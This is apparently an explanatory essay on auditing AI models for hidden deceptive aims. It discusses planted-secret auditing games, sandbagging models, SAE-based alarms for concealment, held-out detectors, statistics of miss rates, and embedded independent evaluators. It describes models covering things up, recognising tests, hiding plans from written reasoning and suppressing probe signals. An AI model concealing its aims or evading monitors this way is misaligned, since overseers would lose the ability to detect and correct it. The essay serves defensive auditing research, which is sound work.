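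None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for two audited models and for predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the agent used each tool. The tools' outputs changed the agent's answers, but they misled it or missed the relevant information often enough to offset the cases where they helped. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6%.

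This result should make auditors more cautious about the successes with planted behaviour, but it doesn't contradict them. The models in this study weren't hiding anything, so a capable reader could learn a lot from the conversation, and the tools had less to add. The task also differed, because it involved predicting the effect of an edit to the prompt. An activation might show that a model is representing a grader without showing what the model would have done if the prompt hadn't mentioned one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about such alternatives. This kind of prediction is therefore a harder test of explanation than many audits need, and a poor test of whether a tool can reveal a secret.

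### Planted secrets and real ones

A common objection to auditing games, and one with good evidence behind it, is that planted behaviours are easier to find than real ones. The model in the game with four teams learned its aim from documents that stated it outright, and it mentioned reward-model biases in 12 of 500 samples that the red team generated from an empty prompt. A real aim might develop gradually from millions of examples, none of which describes it. In AuditBench, behaviours that models learned from descriptions were easier to find than those they learned from demonstrations, which suggests that stating a behaviour in the training data helps auditors find it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's representations in ways researchers can readily interpret.

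Auditors in these games also know roughly what they are looking for. Team 1 found its latent using a sentence based on the phrase "potentially concerning behaviors" from the game's instructions. In a real audit, auditors can't be sure there is anything to find, and a model that deceives strategically can make them confident in a wrong answer.

But some planted behaviours may be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues' red team directly trained its models to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about when or how to do it. A model that sandbagged for its own purposes might have to work that out during the test, and its written reasoning or activations could reveal the plan. In a practice game before the main one, the red team made little effort to avoid detection. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models and correctly cleared the three that weren't sandbagging.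 Models that become deceptive by accident may be more like those in the practice game, at least until models become good at protecting their own secrets. The unprompted cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview, which left traces in the activations, fit this view.

Both arguments are plausible, but they apply to different auditing games. The success rates for models trained on explicit documents are probably too optimistic, while Taylor and colleagues' results may be too pessimistic for a model that became deceptive by accident. No one has a known way to correct for either bias. In AuditBench, changing how researchers planted and protected the same 14 behaviours moved the average success rate by 29 points, more than the 22 points that the best tool added.

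## Which defences make a clean result worth more

A clean result is worth more when a deceptive model is less likely to get one. Auditors can reduce the chance that such a model passes, but they have to make most of the important choices before they start looking for a hidden aim. Early choices also limit later ones. For example, if the dictionary has no latent for concealment, reading the other latents carefully won't make up for it.

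### Preparing the dictionary

Auditors first have to decide whether to train a new dictionary on the audited model or reuse one from an earlier version. Reuse takes less compute but risks a false pass, because the old dictionary may lack relevant latents or have outdated labels.

A new SAE helps only if its training text contains something like the behaviour, as the automated audits in the reward-model game showed. Auditors of a real model can't know which documents matter, but they can add transcripts from post-training and real use to the usual web text. The gain may be modest. When Smith and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE on chat data, they recovered only about a fifth of the performance it lost on unfamiliar prompts.

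Covering three layers with five seeds each means training 15 SAEs, and the next version of the model needs another 15. Auditors who can't train that many can still collect new passages from the current model for the few dozen latents they use as alarms, and check whether the old labels fit.

Auditors also need to know where the SAE came from, because a tampered one can change a model's behaviour while barely changing several standard quality scores, as Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*. It is safest for auditors to train the SAE themselves. Otherwise, they should ask for a record of the data and code, and for a checksum, a short code that reveals whether anyone has altered the file. A model other than the one under audit should write the feature labels, because a language model can write misleading labels that score well.

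### Null baselines and named behaviours

Null baselines protect against trusting a dictionary that has learned little. Scoring a random or shuffled dictionary requires no training, so auditors have little reason to skip it. Randomising the language model takes more compute because it requires training a new SAE, but auditors could do this once for each SAE design instead of once per audit.

The null score should then replace guessing as the baseline. In Chanin's five-latent probing test, Google's SAE was 72% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, but only 45% of the way from the null score.

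A dictionary can score better than every null model and still lack a latent for a behaviour the auditors are looking for, so they also need a separate test for each behaviour on their list. They can collect examples of the behaviour from long sessions like those the audit will cover, along with harmless passages that resemble it, such as a villain's lines in a story. They then use the harmless passages to set the alarm's threshold and report what share of the real examples trigger it. For any behaviour they can elicit, the error-term check shows whether the latents carry it at all.

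The false alarm rate largely determines how many transcripts need review. Using its monitor, Anthropic estimated that cover-ups happened in fewer than one in a million transcripts. If the rate were one in a million, an alarm that went off on 1% of harmless transcripts would flag about 10,000 of them for every cover-up. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce that to 100, but the alarm would also miss more real cases, as the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* did at a stricter threshold. Developers will therefore need automated readers to sort the flagged transcripts, and auditors should measure how many real cases those readers wrongly dismiss.

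This kind of testing covers only behaviours that someone has thought to name, but it turns "we found no deception" into a narrower claim that others can check, such as "our alarm catches 60% of falsified test reports, and it flagged none".

### How much a perfect record proves

Auditors can test the whole process, including their own judgement, by running it on models with planted secrets. Even a perfect record on a small number of models leaves a lot of room for misses. Suppose the auditors find all 14 of 14 planted secrets. If their true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − m)¹⁴. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate that would make this chance 5%:

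(1 − m)¹⁴ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19

The auditors could therefore be missing up to about 19% of such models. The running example assumes a 10% prior chance of deception and a 95% pass rate for innocent models. With a 19% miss rate, a model that passes would have a 2.2% chance of being deceptive. With a 5% miss rate, that chance would be about 0.6%.

To bring the upper limit under 5%, the auditors need n successes in a row, where:

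0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 59

A single miss raises the requirement to 92 successes out of 93. Getting the limit under 1% takes 299 straight successes.

These figures assume that the models are independent. AuditBench has 56 models, but they are four versions of each of 14 behaviours, so finding every secret would be worth somewhere between 14 and 56 independent cases. The limit would be about 5.2% only if all 56 were independent. Models that auditors used to tune their tools shouldn't count. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their models, covering six of the behaviours, to develop and compare tools.

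Researchers can build dozens of models with planted secrets because planting one doesn't require training a whole network. Sheshadri and colleagues trained small sets of additional weights and merged them into an existing model. Models made this way may be less realistic, since a small, concentrated change could be easier to find than an aim that developed throughout training.

The set should also include innocent models, because an auditor who accused every model would have a perfect record on the guilty ones. By the same arithmetic, an auditor who clears 14 out of 14 innocent models could still have a false accusation rate of up to about 19%.

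### Confirming that the alarms work

An inactive latent is weak evidence against concealment if the model doesn't use that latent when it conceals something. Before the audit, auditors can instruct or train the model to conceal a fact and check whether the latent activates. They can then test whether suppressing the latent makes concealment less common and amplifying it makes concealment more common.

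Random latents provide a baseline for the alarm latent's effect. With ten random latents, an alarm latent no different from them would still have the largest effect by chance in one test out of 11, or one out of 20 with 19 random latents. Anthropic used ten in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which was enough for a fairly convincing result because several test-awareness directions stood out from them.

With 100 prompts, 19 random latents and steering in both directions, testing the first alarm latent requires 4,000 replies. Each further latent adds only 200, because it can be compared with the same random latents. A developer can easily generate this many replies. Interpreting them is harder, since strong steering can make a model incoherent or, as in AuditBench, produce false confessions.

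A model may use different latents when it conceals something on request, as in the rehearsal, than when it does so to serve its own aim. Auditors should discard an alarm that fails the rehearsal, but a pass shows only that the alarm works in a case they arranged.

### Comparing with an earlier checkpoint

Tests for specific problems miss any problem that nobody thought to test for. Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint can help auditors find some of these, because they start from what changed and then work out what it means.

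Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in narrow subjects, which made it misbehave on unrelated prompts. They then used an SAE to compare the fine-tuned model with the original, ranked the latents by how much their activity had risen, and steered the original model with the top 1,000 to find which ones caused misbehaviour. The latent with the strongest effect, which they called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

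This latent also gave an early warning. Depending on the subject, the model began to misbehave on OpenAI's tests when between 25% and 75% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. In some cases the latent was already more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, when the tests still showed no misbehaviour. For an auditor this is one of the more encouraging results about SAEs, but the models weren't trying to hide anything, and the researchers already knew which fine-tuning data was incorrect.

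Some comparisons don't need an SAE. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the same unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning and took the average difference in activations over the first few tokens. Adding that difference to the model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. They found such traces in models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

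The traces were much weaker when the fine-tuning data was more varied, as it normally is in post-training. A developer's final model will also differ from its early checkpoints in thousands of harmless ways, so the auditors will have many changes to sort through.

Comparing checkpoints takes little effort if the developer has kept them and one dictionary works on both. The comparison can't reveal an aim that both checkpoints share, so auditors should choose at least one from before the training they suspect, and preferably one from before post-training began.

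### Keeping some tools out of training

Even the best-tested detector loses much of its value if training has taught the model not to trigger it. Before post-training begins, the developer and auditors can agree on a set of tools to keep out of it. No one should use these tools' output as a reward, show it to the people who rate replies, or use it to choose between checkpoints.

Holding a tool back also lets the developer check the tools it did use. Suppose a developer trains the model with a penalty for setting off one deception probe and holds back another. If the penalised probe stops firing but the other doesn't, training has probably suppressed the signal without changing the behaviour. If both stop firing, it is more likely that the behaviour itself has changed. This isn't certain, because McGuinness and colleagues found that concealment can carry over to monitors not used in training.

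Training on internal signals can improve a model, but a developer can't train with a tool that it reserves for audits. A reserved tool also loses some of its independence from training each time it finds a problem, because a responsible developer will change the training in response. Anthropic said that it sometimes did this with Mythos Preview. Developers can't avoid this without ignoring what the tool finds, but they can log every occasion when its results influenced training and give the log to the auditors. A pass deserves more weight if the log has no entries for that tool than if it has ten.

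### Combining methods that fail differently

Suppose two methods each miss half of all deceptive models. The chance that both miss the same model is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If methods A and B fail independently, a deceptive model has a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of passing both. If B misses every deceptive model that A misses, the chance is 0.5 × 1, or 50%, and B adds nothing. In the running example, a pass from one method lowers the chance of deception from 10% to 5.5%. A pass from a second method lowers it to 3.0% if the two are independent, but leaves it at 5.5% if they always fail together.

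A second method usually brings more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of innocent models, two independent methods will between them flag 9.75%.

Overall success rates don't show whether two methods fail on the same behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified a planted tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary conversation and 41 of 64 with summaries from Petri. For a planted attitude to animal welfare, it succeeded in 60 of 64 runs with conversation and 37 of 64 with Petri. The two set-ups had nearly equal totals, 77 and 78 successes out of 128, although each was better at finding a different behaviour.

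Auditors should therefore choose methods that depend on different evidence. An SAE and a probe on the same layer both fail if the relevant computation happens elsewhere. If the same language model interprets the output of two tools, its blind spots can cause both to fail. Searching the training data and black-box prompting both complement an SAE well, because neither depends on reading activations.

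Two tools will also disagree if they are noisy, so weak agreement between them doesn't prove they are independent. A direct test is to run both on the same models with planted secrets and count the secrets that both miss. It also helps if different people use each tool and write down their conclusions before comparing notes. Otherwise one misleading result can misdirect the whole audit, as Petri's summaries sometimes misdirected the AuditBench agents.

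### Admitting independent auditors

A developer that audits its own model could follow every step above and still leave out a failed checkpoint or an inconvenient tool. Outsiders would then overestimate what the pass was worth. Independent auditors can reduce this risk if they see the whole process and can publish what they find.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal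 AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said its purpose was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and indicate which findings depended on the missing material.

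Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on important points, but they know this. The arrangement also allowed public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both documents show how the access works, but neither is an audit for hidden aims, so they don't show how well outsiders can detect deception.

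OpenAI announced its own programme with four assessors in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors' tasks and terms differ considerably.

Apollo Research has the task closest to deception. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI promises to give Apollo selected training checkpoints and records of interventions in training. An outsider could use these to check whether anyone had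 trained against an alarm.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

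METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. Its findings can help OpenAI learn how often those tests and monitors miss behaviour that nobody planted, although METR could miss some of the same cases.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment and will see the unedited written reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one internal model. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce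 also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four whose stated method is to analyse model internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to debug and improve training, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable, but it isn't an independent interpretability audit with a public verdict. Using its findings in training also puts the same tools under the pressure described earlier.

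Critics consider the programme too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

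The criticism is strong where it concerns blind spots, because an assessor who sees only what it has asked for can't easily find out about a tool that the developer tried and dropped. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint also couldn't have caught problems such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluations with broad access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

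Independence also doesn't improve the tools. Outside auditors who rely on the developer's SAE will miss whatever it leaves out, so their agreement with the developer's auditors will look like stronger confirmation than it is.

### What role audits can play

Researchers disagree about how much these defences could eventually achieve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei compared the process to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a treatment and scanning again.

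Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability was unlikely to become highly reliable on its own, partly because the tools are imperfect and partly because it is very hard to prove that something is absent from a model. He didn't think black-box methods would become highly reliable either. He recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, each of which might catch what the others missed.

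The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because detecting most problems is a fairly weak standard for clearing a model. In the running example, a clean result from an audit that catches 60% of deceptive models lowers the chance of deception only from 10% to 4.5%. If the audit catches 90%, which is nearer to what people expect of a medical scan, the chance falls to about 1.2%. Results from auditing games are far below that detection rate for models with well-protected secrets, so Nanda has the stronger argument for now. Another weakness in Amodei's comparison with medicine is that repeated rounds of scanning and retraining can select for models that the scan misses, whereas tumours don't adapt to scans.

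Nanda's alternative depends on the layers failing for different reasons, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has given reason to worry that they won't. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI systems could deteriorate. They consider written reasoning the most informative signal at present, but think it is under significant pressure. Models that recognise tests and adjust their behaviour already threaten the validity of some alignment audits. If a more capable model is better both at recognising tests and at keeping plans out of its written reasoning, two layers weaken at once, and multiplying their miss rates underestimates the chance that both miss a deceptive model.

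This makes white-box methods more valuable, because a model that behaves perfectly in a test may still represent internally that it is being tested. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues call these methods a "promising backstop" but don't think they are mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere. Simple probes are starting to be used in production, while more advanced tools are still experimental in audits. The institute's assessment therefore supports Nanda's view of what interpretability can do today, but it also gives a reason to pursue Amodei's goal more urgently.

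Speaking for himself, Jordan Taylor, the report's first author, is more optimistic about the present. He thinks auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have planted if the model is aware of it, either by using white-box methods or by writing the opening words of the model's replies. He considers secrets that a model isn't aware of much harder to find, including behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A strategically deceptive model would probably be aware of its aim, so it would be among the easier cases for now. Taylor expects this advantage for auditors to shrink as models get better at subverting oversight and take on work that people find harder to check.
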